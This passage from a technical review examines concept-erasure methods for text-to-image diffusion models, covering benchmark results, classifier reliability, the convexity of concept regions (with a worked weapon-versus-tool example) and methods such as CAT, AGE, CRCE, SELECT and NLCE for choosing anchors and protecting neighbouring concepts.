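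ESD retrains the image network, MACE edits the attention keys and values, and AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder. Yet all three preserved between 64% and 66% of similar objects in EraseBench, and between 54% and 56% of other concepts in SEE. How strongly a method erases and which concepts it protects seem to matter more than which part of the model it changes.

These comparisons leave out most edits to the prompt embedding. EraseBench, SEE, HUB and EMMA include none that act during generation, such as SAFREE or Semantic Surgery. *Erasure or Erosion?* includes SAFREE, but only for nudity. None of the five tests CE-SDWV or the attention-value edit AdaVD.

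The evidence on how AdaVD affects neighbours therefore comes mainly from papers that propose a method, and is mostly FID scores. These scores are low, but they aren't reliably higher for concepts closer to the target. In the results that Upman and colleagues reproduce, erasing Snoopy changed pictures of legislators (6.07) slightly more than those of Mickey Mouse (5.72). Erasing Van Gogh changed Andy Warhol's style (8.36) far more than Monet's (2.66), although Monet's style is closer to Van Gogh's. FID may partly reflect how much the images of a concept vary, so it is a poor guide to which neighbours are most at risk.

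### How far to trust the classifiers

A method can appear to preserve other concepts well on one test and poorly on another. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) compared 11 methods and measured preservation on COCO captions. After erasing objects, ten of the 11 kept at least 96% of the original CLIP score, including Receler, which had the best overall score for objects. Receler's results were very different on EraseBench, which tested prompts for tigers after erasing cats.

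Recognition tests are more informative, but they check only whether an image shows what its prompt asked for. If a model with "cat" erased fails to produce a tiger when prompted, the image might contain a house cat, a distorted tiger or no animal at all. A house cat would mean that the erased concept had survived and appeared in its neighbour's place, while the other two results would mean that the neighbour was damaged. The reported percentages don't distinguish these cases. In one EraseBench example, after MACE had erased "cat", a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced the landscape without the tiger.

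A classifier can also fail on images from the unedited model. CLIP recognised only 37% of that model's images for "goat" but 98% for "Nubian goat", so the low score for "goat" after erasure is weak evidence that the edit had an effect. Recognition of "seal" rose from 53% to 74% after UCE was applied to erase it, while recognition of "fur seal" fell from 95% to 55%. "Seal" can also mean a stamp, which may have confused the model, the classifier or both. In EMMA, MACE also raised recognition of random other celebrities from 78.7% to 89.9%, and it isn't clear why erasing one person would make others easier to recognise.

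Images of a neighbouring concept can remain recognisable after an erasure but become more distorted. UCE had the best recognition scores in EraseBench, but after it erased "cat", the score for freedom from distortion in related images fell from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly below the scores for MACE and AdvUnlearn. Eleven people compared pairs of images from the unedited model and from models edited with UCE. They generally preferred the unedited model's images and saw fewer distortions in them, but were closer to neutral on which images matched the prompts better.

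Different automatic judges tend to agree. SEE used CLIP and three vision-language models, whose average scores for preserved concepts differed by no more than about three percentage points for any method. In EraseBench, a vision-language model that answered questions about the images found similar objects present 89.0% of the time before erasure, 83.1% after AdvUnlearn, 80.3% after UCE and 67.1% after MACE. CLIP's scores for the neighbours of "cat" and "goat" ranked the methods in the same order.

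Agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, however. HUB's main judge was right about 83% of the time on separate sets of Disney characters and art styles. That is accurate enough to trust that UCE preserves neighbours better than ESD (53.5% against 26.0%), but not that it preserves them better than CA (52.8%).

The classifier's errors may also be most common between a target and its neighbours, where they matter most. In the tests of Semantic Surgery, a detector misidentified trucks as automobiles. A classifier that confuses a target with its neighbour could count a target that was not erased as a well-preserved neighbour. People would have to label the images, including those the classifier accepted, to measure how often this happens.

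## Weapons, tools and concept regions that are not convex

The shape of the border between a target concept and its neighbours could cause problems for erasure methods and for the classifiers that judge them. Han and colleagues write that AdaVD, which removes a target's direction from the attention values, "assumes linear separability, which fails for non-convex concept regions". They give "weapon" and "tool" as their example.

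The remark is a single clause in their review of earlier work, and they never test the pair. Their experiments erase cartoon characters, artists' styles, animals and a few abstract concepts. The closest experiment erases "violence", "shooting" and "pornography" together. AdaVD lowered the CLIP score for "shooting" from 27.37 to 20.92, but the only permitted concept in that test was Hello Kitty, which is far from the border.

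Wang and colleagues assume that the value vectors of several targets are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. This assumption concerns only the targets and doesn't require a flat boundary between a target and the permitted concepts.

The criticism also mixes three difficulties: some objects are both weapons and tools, the region of weapons may not be convex, and deleting a direction is different from drawing a boundary.

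### When a knife is both

A knife is a tool in a kitchen and a weapon in a robbery. Like "bleeding" in Park and colleagues' lists, the word can fall inside or outside the concept being erased, so an edit has to use the context.

A word's vector in CLIP depends only on the word itself and the words before it. "Knife" therefore gets different vectors in "a chef holding a knife" and "a robber holding a knife", but the same vector in "a knife held by a chef" and "a knife held by a robber". The last two prompts differ only in the vectors of later tokens, including the end-of-text token. AdaVD evaluates each token separately, so it would treat "knife" identically in both. Semantic Surgery and CALM score the whole prompt, so they could in principle respond to the difference.

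### Non-convex sets can be separable

A flat boundary can always divide two convex regions that don't overlap. Non-convex regions can be linearly separable too. For example, a straight line can divide a crescent from anything that lies well to one side of it. The line fails only if something permitted sits inside the crescent's hollow.

A flat boundary can separate two finite sets of points exactly when no weighted average of points in one set equals a weighted average of points in the other. So "weapon" and "tool" could be linearly separable even if the region of weapons is not convex, depending on whether tools lie among the weighted averages of different weapons.

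### A worked example

Suppose that "gun" is at (2, 0), "sword" is at (0, 2), and a tool is at (1, 1), halfway between them. In two dimensions, a flat boundary is a straight line, and one side of it is a half-plane, the set of points x for which a·x ≥ b. If both weapons are in the half-plane, then

a·(1, 1) = ½ a·(2, 0) + ½ a·(0, 2) ≥ b

so the tool is in it too. No straight line can put both weapons on one side and the tool on the other.

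Deleting a direction does even worse, because the average of the two weapons is (1, 1), which is where the tool is. The table compares projecting out that average direction with three other edits. The AdaVD rows use its settings for characters, styles and celebrities.

| Edit | "gun" (2, 0) | "sword" (0, 2) | Tool (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weapons' average direction | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
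| Delete both weapons' directions | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| AdaVD, with "gun" and "sword" as targets | about (−2, 0) | about (0, −2) | (1, 1) |
| AdaVD, with one target at (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | about (−1, −1) |

Deleting the average direction removes the tool entirely, while each weapon keeps 71% of its length. Deleting both directions removes everything.

AdaVD succeeds when the user names both weapons, even though no flat boundary separates them from the tool. It acts only on values within about 22 degrees of a target, and the tool is 45 degrees from each weapon. Two separate cones do not form a convex region, so AdaVD doesn't need linear separability in the way that Han and colleagues suggest. But if the user gives only the general word "weapon", and its vector lies between the two kinds, AdaVD removes the tool and keeps both weapons. Han and colleagues do not examine whether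 the real vector for "weapon" lies between those for "gun" and "sword".

No line can separate the tool from the weapons in this example, but only because the tool lies exactly on the segment between them. If the tool moves slightly, to (0.9, 0.9), the line x + y = 1.9 separates it from both weapons. Deleting the average direction still removes the tool completely, because the tool still points in that direction.

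Deleting one concept by projection can damage another even when the two are easy to separate. If a weapon lies at (3, 1) and a tool at (1, 1), the vertical line x = 2 separates them. But projecting out the weapon's direction leaves the tool's vector with only 45% of its length, because the cosine between the two vectors is 0.89.

Drawings in two dimensions also make separation look harder than it is in a text embedding. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 769 points into any two groups, unless the points line up in some special way. A boundary may therefore fit a few hundred example prompts perfectly only because there are so many dimensions, and it may fail on new prompts.

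### Several flat boundaries

A non-convex target doesn't always need a curved boundary. In the original example, suppose each point belongs to the nearest of "gun", "sword" and the tool. The tool's region is then a diagonal strip between the lines x − y = 1 and y − x = 1, with guns on one side and swords on the other. This strip is the permitted region, and it is convex with flat edges, even though the weapons region is in two pieces and isn't convex.

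An edit could use both lines to move "gun" to the nearest point on the strip, (1.5, 0.5), and leave the tool where it is. CALM does something similar when it selects several categories for a prompt, but it has only one boundary per category, so it would need separate categories for guns and swords.

The example also shows why deletion can leave a concept recoverable. After the average direction is removed, the weapons are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and the tool is at (0, 0). No straight line separates the weapons from the tool, but a rule based on vector length does. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes this as a general limit of linear methods, because nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure. It calls nonlinear erasure largely an open problem and warns that nonlinear edits may destroy unrelated information. An image network is nonlinear, so it could in principle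 use the information a projection leaves behind.

### Gärdenfors and natural concepts

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent concepts as regions of a geometric space, where distance stands for dissimilarity, and that the regions of natural concepts are convex. Convexity would help a learner generalise from a few examples, because anything between two apples in the space would also be an apple.

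Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that convex regions also arise when people classify things by the nearest prototype, or typical example. The diagonal strip in the worked example is a region of this kind. "Weapon" would need at least two prototypes in that example, and the union of their regions is not convex.

The thesis applies only to natural concepts. Tětková and colleagues cite an account in which these are often concepts that many languages have a word for and people learn without much instruction. "Weapon" may qualify, but a category such as "content that breaks this website's rules" probably does not. Joining two convex concepts with "and" gives another convex region, but joining them with "or" may not. A safeguard that blocks violence, nudity or hate could therefore easily target a non-convex region, even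 if each category is convex. "Weapon" could have the same problem, because guns, swords and clubs share a purpose but don't look much alike.

Convex regions can overlap too, so two of them can both contain the knife. In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) trained a network that represents each concept as a bell-shaped distribution instead of a region with a sharp edge, which allows for vague cases. They tested it on simple coloured shapes and left overlapping concepts, such as "red" and "dark red", for future work.

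Some erasure methods depend directly on convexity. *Beyond Text Prompts* trains on weighted averages of target prompts and treats every average as another example of the target. In the worked example, the tool would therefore be treated as an example of the target too.

### Convexity in trained networks

Tětková and colleagues measured how far the thesis holds for neural networks. They tested models for images, speech, text, human movement and blood cells, both before and after fine-tuning the models to classify their data. They used two scores:

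- **Straight-line convexity:** They took two examples that the model put in the same class, and chose ten evenly spaced points on the line between their internal vectors. They then passed each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the model still put in that class.
- **Graph convexity:** They linked each example to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two examples of the same class. The score is the share of the steps along the way that also belong to the class. This allows for classes that follow a curved surface.

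Both kinds of convexity were common. In the movement model, the straight-line score was about 80% in the first layer before fine-tuning. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after it, while random labels would give about 12%.

Some of this convexity is built in. Each model's last step calculates a linear score for every class and picks the highest, and Tětková and colleagues prove that this always produces convex regions in the last layer, so a straight-line score of 100% there is not evidence of what the model has learned. The scores in earlier layers are more informative, though the model's own predictions define the classes there too. If the true labels define the classes instead, the regions need not be convex even in the last layer.

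The text results are the most relevant to prompts. Tětková and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Before fine-tuning, the straight-line score rose sharply in the second half of the network, while the graph score stayed roughly constant. Even after fine-tuning, the graph score was below 100% in the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suggest that closely related topics are so close together that the shortest path between two posts on one topic can pass through another topic. Neighbouring concepts in a text embedding might be mixed in the same way.

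The Technical University of Denmark announced in *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) that the more convex a model's regions are, the better it learns a specialised task. The link is real but weak, with convexity accounting for only about 5% of the variation. A class's convexity before fine-tuning correlated with the model's success in recognising it afterwards at 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the straight-line score. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that convexity in image models correlates with how closely the models match human judgements. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) uses Gärdenfors's theory to interpret another image model, DINO, and treats its visual concepts as convex regions instead of directions.

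These results make convexity a reasonable starting assumption for ordinary categories. But they come from models that sort each item into exactly one class, so they can't show what happens to an object that belongs to two classes. None of the results involves CLIP's text encoder or a diffusion model.

### Conditioned Activation Transport

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) designed a safeguard for regions that are not convex. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), changes a model's activations, the vectors its layers produce while it makes an image. It does not change the model's weights.

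CAT learns from 2,300 pairs of prompts that describe similar scenes, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a person growing lettuce in a kitchen, and the unsafe prompt describes a person growing marijuana in a hidden room. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the pairs, which cover 23 kinds of harm. Chrabąszcz and colleagues say they kept only pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.7. However, they report 2,300 pairs both before and after this filter, and one of their published examples has a similarity of 0.684.

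In some pairs of prompts, the vector changes little when a tool becomes a weapon. In one pair about a hobbyist's craft knife, the vectors for the safe and unsafe prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.949.

In each layer that CAT edits, it averages the activations of all the tokens to get z̄. It then replaces each token's activation z with

z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

T maps unsafe activations to safe ones, α sets the strength of the shift, and C is a gate that equals 1 to apply the shift or 0 to leave the activations unchanged. Every token receives the same shift.

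The map is z̄ plus the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer. The network's output starts at zero, so the untrained map changes nothing. For a safe activation z_s and its unsafe partner z_u, training minimises

‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + λ‖z_s − T(z_s)‖

The first term trains the map to move unsafe activations to their safe partners. The second penalises changes to activations that are already safe, so the map itself learns which activations to leave nearly unchanged.

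Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested three gates. One opens inside a box around the unsafe examples, another on the unsafe side of a flat boundary, and the third inside an ellipsoid that follows the spread of the unsafe examples. All three shapes are convex, so none of the gates can fit a crescent-shaped region or exclude a permitted concept that lies between two unsafe ones. If unsafe regions are not convex, the map has to account for that because the gates cannot.

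### The crescent and XOR tests

Chrabąszcz and colleagues first compared CAT's map with two linear methods on invented points in two dimensions. ActAdd shifts every point by the difference between the safe and unsafe averages. Linear-ACT rescales each coordinate separately and then adds a shift.

In the simplest test, the safe and unsafe points formed two round clusters, and all three methods worked. In the next, the unsafe points formed a wide oval and the safe points a tall one with the same centre. ActAdd did nothing because the two groups had the same average, and Linear-ACT squeezed the points into a thin vertical strip. Only CAT matched the tall oval. But Linear-ACT's formula can also turn a wide oval into a tall one, by shrinking it sideways and stretching it upwards, so this test does not show that the map has to be nonlinear.

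In the crescent test, the unsafe points formed a crescent and the safe points a compact cluster. CAT turned the crescent into the cluster. Linear-ACT shrank it until it fitted within the cluster's range, but it was still a crescent. Linear-ACT therefore failed to match the shape, but it did move the points in among the safe ones, which might be enough to stop unsafe images.

The XOR test is named after "exclusive or", a rule whose output depends on the combination of two inputs. Four clusters of points sat at the corners of a square. Two opposite clusters had to move inwards and the other two outwards, much as the right treatment of "knife" depends on what else is in the scene. ActAdd and Linear-ACT applied a compromise between the conflicting directions, which left the points scattered across several destinations. CAT moved each cluster to its own destination.

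This is the stronger test because no single shift or rescaling could pass it. It measures whether a map can send different groups in different directions. That can be difficult even when a flat boundary divides safe points from unsafe ones, so the test does not measure linear separability.

### Results on Z-Image and Infinity

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then tested CAT on two recent image models, the single-stream diffusion transformer Z-Image and the autoregressive model Infinity. They edited the second half of each model's text and image components, because editing early layers ruined the pictures. They used ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, to judge the images. The unsafe prompts were plain descriptions, not adversarial prompts.

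The table gives each method's best settings. "Affine" is a more flexible linear map that can also rotate the activations. The CLIP scores are for COCO captions, and 0.35 here corresponds to 35 in the earlier tables.

| Method | Z-Image: ASR | Z-Image: CLIP score | Infinity: ASR | Infinity: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.91% | 0.35 | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| ActAdd | 9.57% | 0.34 | 12.17% | 0.32 |
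| Linear-ACT | 2.61% | 0.22 | 2.61% | 0.16 |
| Affine | 8.70% | 0.25 | 3.48% | 0.10 |
| CAT without the second loss term | 9.13% | 0.34 | 11.30% | 0.25 |
| CAT | 6.96% | 0.33 | 4.78% | 0.32 |

CAT has the best balance of safety and image quality on Infinity, where Linear-ACT and the affine map produced fewer unsafe images only by ruining the pictures. CAT's lead over ActAdd on Z-Image is small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 230 prompts, a tenth of the dataset, which would mean that CAT left 16 unsafe images on Z-Image and ActAdd left 22. On Infinity, CAT would have left 11 and ActAdd 28.

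Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that safety is geometrically complex and that no single linear direction can provide it. Another possible explanation for their results is CAT's second loss term, which penalises changes to safe activations. Without that term, CAT's nonlinear map did about as well as ActAdd's constant shift on Z-Image, and on Infinity it lowered the CLIP score much more. Most of CAT's advantage therefore appeared only when the term was included. Their table has no affine map trained with the same penalty, so it can't separate the benefit of a nonlinear map from the benefit of protecting safe examples.

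A test on sexual content alone has the same weakness. On Z-Image, the ASR fell from 41.46% to 7.32% with ActAdd and to 4.68% with CAT, with CLIP scores of 0.34 and 0.33. The test seems to have used only 41 prompts, so the two methods differ by about one image. On Infinity, CAT's ASR was half of ActAdd's (9.76% against 19.51%), but its CLIP score fell to 0.22 while ActAdd's stayed at 0.32. ActAdd did well on Z-Image, although Chrabąszcz and colleagues present these results as evidence that linear methods fail even on a single category.

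### What the gates and the text edits contributed

The gates helped on Infinity but not on Z-Image. CAT's best result on Z-Image used no gate. With the ellipsoid gate, the ASR on that model was 34.78% for all four kinds of map, slightly higher than with no edit, so the gate probably almost never opened. On Infinity, CAT without a gate had an ASR of 2.17% but a CLIP score of only 0.18. The box gate raised the CLIP score to 0.32 and the ASR to 4.78%.

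Chrabąszcz and colleagues also edited the text and image components separately:

| Component edited | Z-Image: ASR | Z-Image: CLIP score | Infinity: ASR | Infinity: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.17% | 0.32 | 30.43% | 0.32 |
| Image only | 35.65% | 0.34 | 33.04% | 0.32 |
| Both | 6.96% | 0.33 | 4.78% | 0.32 |

They write that editing both the text and image components gives the best results, and editing the text alone brings only marginal gains in safety. This holds for Infinity but not for Z-Image, where editing the text alone left about five unsafe images, compared with 16 for editing both, and lowered the CLIP score by only another 0.01. If the table is right, nearly all of CAT's effect on Z-Image came from the text component, and editing the image component as well weakened the erasure.

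### What this means for text embeddings

Even the text-only result doesn't directly test the vectors that SAFREE and AdaVD edit. CAT works on an average over all tokens, in the later layers of the text component, and a concept's region can have a different shape in that average than in the individual tokens. Neither Z-Image nor Infinity is one of the early Stable Diffusion models on which most of the other methods' results depend. CAT's success shows that an edit that varies with the prompt can work well, but not that unsafe concepts form non-convex regions in a text embedding or that a flat boundary would fail there.

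The more direct evidence, from CLIP's own embeddings, is mixed. Xiong and colleagues' single threshold worked well, but they didn't test it on close neighbours. Park and colleagues' linear classifier did well on unsafe terms but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the permitted terms near the border. Possible causes include a curved border, the lack of training examples near the border, and the words that belong on both sides.

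Comparing two classifiers could help tell these causes apart. People would label several thousand prompts about knives, axes and hammers as showing a weapon or a tool, and researchers would train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the prompts' embeddings. If only the nonlinear classifier succeeded on new prompts, the problem would likely be the shape of the boundary. If both failed on the same prompts, the embeddings probably wouldn't contain the context needed to decide, so changing the boundary's shape would not help.

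CAT's paired prompts would also allow a better test of selectivity. Each unsafe prompt in the dataset has a safe partner that describes nearly the same scene, and an edit is likely to damage such close neighbours. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained on these safe prompts but measured the effect on permitted images only with COCO captions.

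## Choosing replacements and neighbours to protect

Every kind of edit needs information about the concepts around its target. CALM gets this from stored pairs of unsafe and permitted terms, and UCE gets it from a preserve set that the user writes. Other methods gather it automatically and use it to choose an anchor, a list of concepts to protect, or both.

### Mapping the damage

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how erasing one concept affects others. Their test set, NetFive, contains 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They generated 500 images of each class and recorded how often a classifier had the right class among its five best guesses. The effect of erasing concept e on concept j is

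Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j)

where G₀ is the original model's score and Gₑ is the score after erasing e. With concepts as points and these differences as arrows between them, the results form a graph.

When the anchor was an empty prompt, most of the damage was to concepts in the target's own group. Erasing "English springer" lowered the scores of other dog breeds and left nearly everything else unchanged. The graph was also asymmetric, so how much erasing A damages B is a poor guide to how much erasing B damages A.

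Two classes, "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells) and "oboe", broke the pattern by getting worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased. The unedited model already generated both less reliably, scoring roughly 60% to 80% where most classes scored nearly 100%. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile classes were "bell cote" and "projector". An unrelated edit can therefore damage a concept that the model already generates poorly, and a list of the target's neighbours would not include that concept.

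Erasing "gun" hardly affected NetFive apart from the two fragile classes. This is little evidence about tools, because the set contains no weapons or hand tools. The scores may also understate damage within a group, because they count an image as correct if the right class is among the classifier's five best guesses. A picture of one spaniel could look more like another breed and still be counted as correct.

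Bui and colleagues then erased one target per group with seven different anchors. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least. Unrelated concepts and the empty prompt harmed concepts related to the target. A broader category, such as "dog" for "English springer", also harmed other breeds and erased the target slightly less completely. The best anchors were closely related concepts, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "school bus" for "garbage truck".

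### AGE: searching for an anchor during training

Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), looks for such a relative while it retrains the image network:

min over the weights, max over a: ‖ε′(c) − ε(a)‖² + λ‖ε′(a) − ε(a)‖²

Here c is the target, a is the anchor, ε and ε′ are the noise predictions of the original and edited models, and λ is 1. Changing the weights to lower the total moves the target's prediction towards the anchor's and keeps the anchor's prediction in place, so the anchor is also the concept that AGE protects. Choosing a to raise the total favours an anchor that differs from the target, which rules out synonyms. It also favours one that the edit has disturbed, which should be a close neighbour of the target.

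The first term alone would favour distant anchors. AGE limits this by searching only the 100 concepts whose text embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target's. The anchor is a weighted mixture of these concepts, with most of the weight on a few.

In the Imagenette test described earlier, which erases five classes and keeps five, a classifier recognised the retained classes in 73.6% of AGE's images, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model and 55.2% for the best of the five older methods. Erased classes remained in 1.9% of AGE's images. AGE's advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where recognition of retained classes fell from 81.7% to 62.5% with AGE and to 53.5% with ESD.

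### CRCE: one list to erase and one to keep

Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) object in *CRCE* to finding neighbours by CLIP similarity. The cosine similarity with "dog" is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.89 for "pig", but only 0.85 for "guide dog" and 0.84 for "hound". No similarity threshold could select guide dogs and hounds for erasure while keeping cats and pigs.

CRCE instead uses a language model, ChatGPT-o1, to generate two lists: 15 other expressions for the target, including synonyms, varieties and descriptions, which should be erased with it, and 15 related concepts that should stay. The model also outputs a certainty grade for each entry, which CRCE converts to a weight between 0.2 and 1.0. Each meaning of an ambiguous word gets its own lists, so the animal "bat" and the sports "bat" are separate targets.

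The training loss is

L = L_ESD + (1/M) Σ wₓ‖ε′(x) − t‖² + (1/N) Σ wᵣ‖ε′(r) − ε(r)‖²

L_ESD is ESD's loss for the target concept, and t is the noise prediction towards which ESD steers the model's prediction for that concept. The first sum steers the predictions for M expressions x towards t as well, and the second keeps the predictions for N related concepts r close to their original values. Each training step draws five expressions and three related concepts at random.

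Xue and colleagues trained on ten entries from each list and kept five for testing, so their results show how the edit affects concepts left out of training. The table gives the share of images in which a vision-language model recognised the requested object. Only CRCE used the "seen" entries in training.

| Method | Target | Seen expressions | Unseen expressions | Seen neighbours | Unseen neighbours |
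|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.3% | 87.2% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| UCE | 1.3% | 8.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| ESD | 3.3% | 37.7% | 39.9% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| CRCE | 1.3% | 12.8% | 26.3% | 85.2% | 79.6% |

CRCE left the unseen neighbours almost as recognisable as before. Erasure carried over less well to unseen expressions, which still produced the erased concept twice as often as seen ones. But the seen and unseen neighbours came from the same list. For "horse", CRCE trained on "mule" and "zebra", and the test used "donkey" and "llama". The protection evidently spreads to similar entries, but the test doesn't cover neighbours missing from the language model's list.

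The comparison with other methods is less reliable. UCE kept only 14.6% of unseen neighbours here, but EraseBench found that it preserved similar objects in 82.7% of images. Xue and colleagues ran UCE with default settings, which may explain part of the gap.

They also conclude that too many entries per step make the edit worse. With ten expressions and ten neighbours, unseen expressions still worked in 54.2% of images, but the figure was 55.8% with one of each and 33.3% with ten expressions and five neighbours. Erasure was weakest whenever the two numbers were equal, which list length doesn't explain.

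A sensible list can also damage other concepts. Erasing "joker" left the model unable to draw Batman, apparently because the list included "Gotham City antagonist" and the model associates Gotham City with Batman.

### SELECT: siblings as anchors and as a border

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes both the anchor and the protected concepts from one pool of "sibling exclusive concepts". Each sibling belongs to the same broader category as the target, but nothing can be both, as with cats and dogs.

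They first compared five kinds of anchor on ten targets, including "knife". They edited the model with SPEED, which calculates new key and value weights without training.

| Kind of anchor | Example for "knife" | Fall in the target's score | Fall in close neighbours' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | kitchen knife | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Similar in appearance | dagger | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| Generic or empty | tool | 12.9% | 2.6% |
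| Sibling | spoon | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | cat | 25.3% | 4.5% |

The scores appear to be CLIP similarities, which stay well above zero even when the target is absent, so all the drops look small. Sibling anchors did the least damage relative to how much they erased, but they were only slightly better than generic anchors on this measure, and unrelated anchors erased far more.

To find siblings, SELECT asks the language model DeepSeek for candidates and scores them in two ways. The first score checks whether a candidate brings the target's associations with it. If the target is "blood", an anchor that also suggests "red" and "wound" could bring the stains back. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, completes sentences such as "{x} often appears with [MASK]", and SELECT calculates

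U(a, c) = S(a) / S(c)

S(a) is the average probability that BERT assigns to the target's associated words when the sentence contains candidate a, and S(c) is the same average when the sentence contains target c. SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest U.

The second score checks whether a candidate fits the target's usual prompts:

CoS(a, c) = average of PPL(prompt with c) / PPL(prompt with a)

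PPL is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The candidate with the highest CoS becomes the anchor, and the next five become the protected set. For "cat", the anchor is "dog" and the protected concepts are raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf. Neither score uses images, so a candidate that looks like the target can pass both.

Zhang and colleagues tested SELECT with SPEED on nine objects. With a fixed anchor such as "ground", the target remained recognisable in 35.6% of images and its synonyms in 44.1%. SELECT cut these to 0.5% and 7.6%. Accuracy on close neighbours was almost the same, at 91.6% with the fixed anchor and 92.5% with SELECT, so most of the gain was in erasure. The fixed-anchor runs also protected unrelated concepts instead of siblings, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of anchor contributed. The tested neighbours were probably the protected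 siblings. If so, the 92.5% doesn't measure how well SELECT preserves neighbours that weren't listed for protection.

The sibling lists also conflict when there are many targets, because one celebrity's sibling may also be a target. When erasing 100 celebrities, Zhang and colleagues dropped the sibling lists and protected the same 100 people in every run. With MACE as the editing method, SELECT's anchors lowered recognition of the erased celebrities from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the others also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%.

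More specific anchors also worsened image quality when the erased concept was nudity. Replacing "a person wearing clothes" with anchors such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" reduced nudity detections for MACE on I2P from 80 to 33 but raised FID on COCO from 9.2 to 14.3.

### NLCE: removing the target and restoring its neighbours

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, search Wikipedia titles for neighbours. Their method, NLCE, starts with the titles whose embeddings are most similar to the target's. It discards abstract terms and pages with few views, then generates ten images of each remaining concept and ranks the concepts by how much their images resemble the target's.

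The embeddings of the target and of its neighbours each give a set of main directions through an SVD. NLCE combines them in the matrix

P = (I − βP_F) + γP_N P_F

and applies it to the key and value weights. P_F projects onto the target's directions and P_N onto the neighbours', with more weight on the stronger directions in each. The first part removes the target's component. The second takes what P_F found and puts back the portion that the neighbours share. The settings β and γ control the two strengths.

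The vectors from the PARSE example show the effect. The target is "weapon" at (0.6, 0.8), the only neighbour is "tool" at (0, 1), and β = γ = 1. P changes "weapon" to (0, 0.8) and "tool" to (−0.48, 1). It also moves "kitchen knife", which is on neither list, from (0.28, 0.96) to (−0.28, 0.96).

"Knife" moves by 0.56, compared with 0.94 under ordinary projection, so restoring the "tool" direction helps a neighbour that nobody listed for protection. But all three words move exactly 60% as far as under projection. In this example, the restoring term protects the shared direction by weakening the whole edit, which leaves "weapon" with 80% of its length.

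Two more stages deal with what remains of the target. At each denoising step, NLCE runs the U-Net once to find the image locations that still attend to tokens close to the target. It then runs the U-Net again with less attention to those tokens at those locations, and sets the image features to zero where the attention was strongest.

Shi and colleagues tested NLCE on dog breeds and flowers, where neighbours are very close. The table shows how often classifiers recognised each class after the methods erased ten breeds or ten flowers at once.

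| Method | Erased breeds | Other breeds | Erased flowers | Other flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 3.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 23.3% |
| AdaVD | 34.4% | 60.0% | 42.4% | 69.3% |
| GLoCE | 78.0% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| NLCE | 26.8% | 91.9% | 24.4% | 91.8% |

AdaVD did far more damage here than the low FID scores in Wang and colleagues' paper would suggest. Even when AdaVD erased only the bluetick, a breed of hunting dog, the classifier recognised other breeds in just 60.8% of images.

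NLCE preserved the most, but its neighbour lists may not be the main reason. It kept 91.9% of other breeds after erasing ten, but only 75.9% after erasing the bluetick alone and 79.1% after erasing the Chesapeake Bay retriever alone. With several targets, NLCE first checks which of them a prompt mentions or resembles and applies only the matching edits, so most prompts for other breeds were probably not edited at all. The 91.9% also stayed exactly the same when γ changed from 0.8 to 1.2, which would be surprising if the restoring term had produced it.

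The lists contain some odd entries. The neighbours of "alpine sea holly", a thistle-like flower, include Flor de la Mar (a Portuguese ship) and Mount Sunflower (a hill in Kansas). For the dog breed "Chow", NLCE returned names that only sound similar, such as Chi-Chi's, Wendy Choo and Shou Zi Chew, and failed to erase the breed. When Shi and colleagues specified "Chow (Dog Breed)", the list changed to Pomeranians, Welsh corgis and other dogs.

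### GrOCE: a graph that widens the erasure

Han and colleagues also map the concepts near the target, but their method, GrOCE, erases the nearest ones instead of protecting them. It builds a graph with a node for each token in the text encoder's vocabulary and links pairs with high cosine similarity. The threshold for a link starts at 0.3 and is higher for tokens whose similarities to their neighbours vary more.

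GrOCE takes the nodes within two links of the target and spreads a score outwards from it:

s = exp(−φL) · Y

Y is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, L is a matrix that describes the links, and φ = 3 controls how far the score spreads. The eight highest-scoring concepts form the target's cluster. GrOCE then measures each prompt token's overlap with the cluster,
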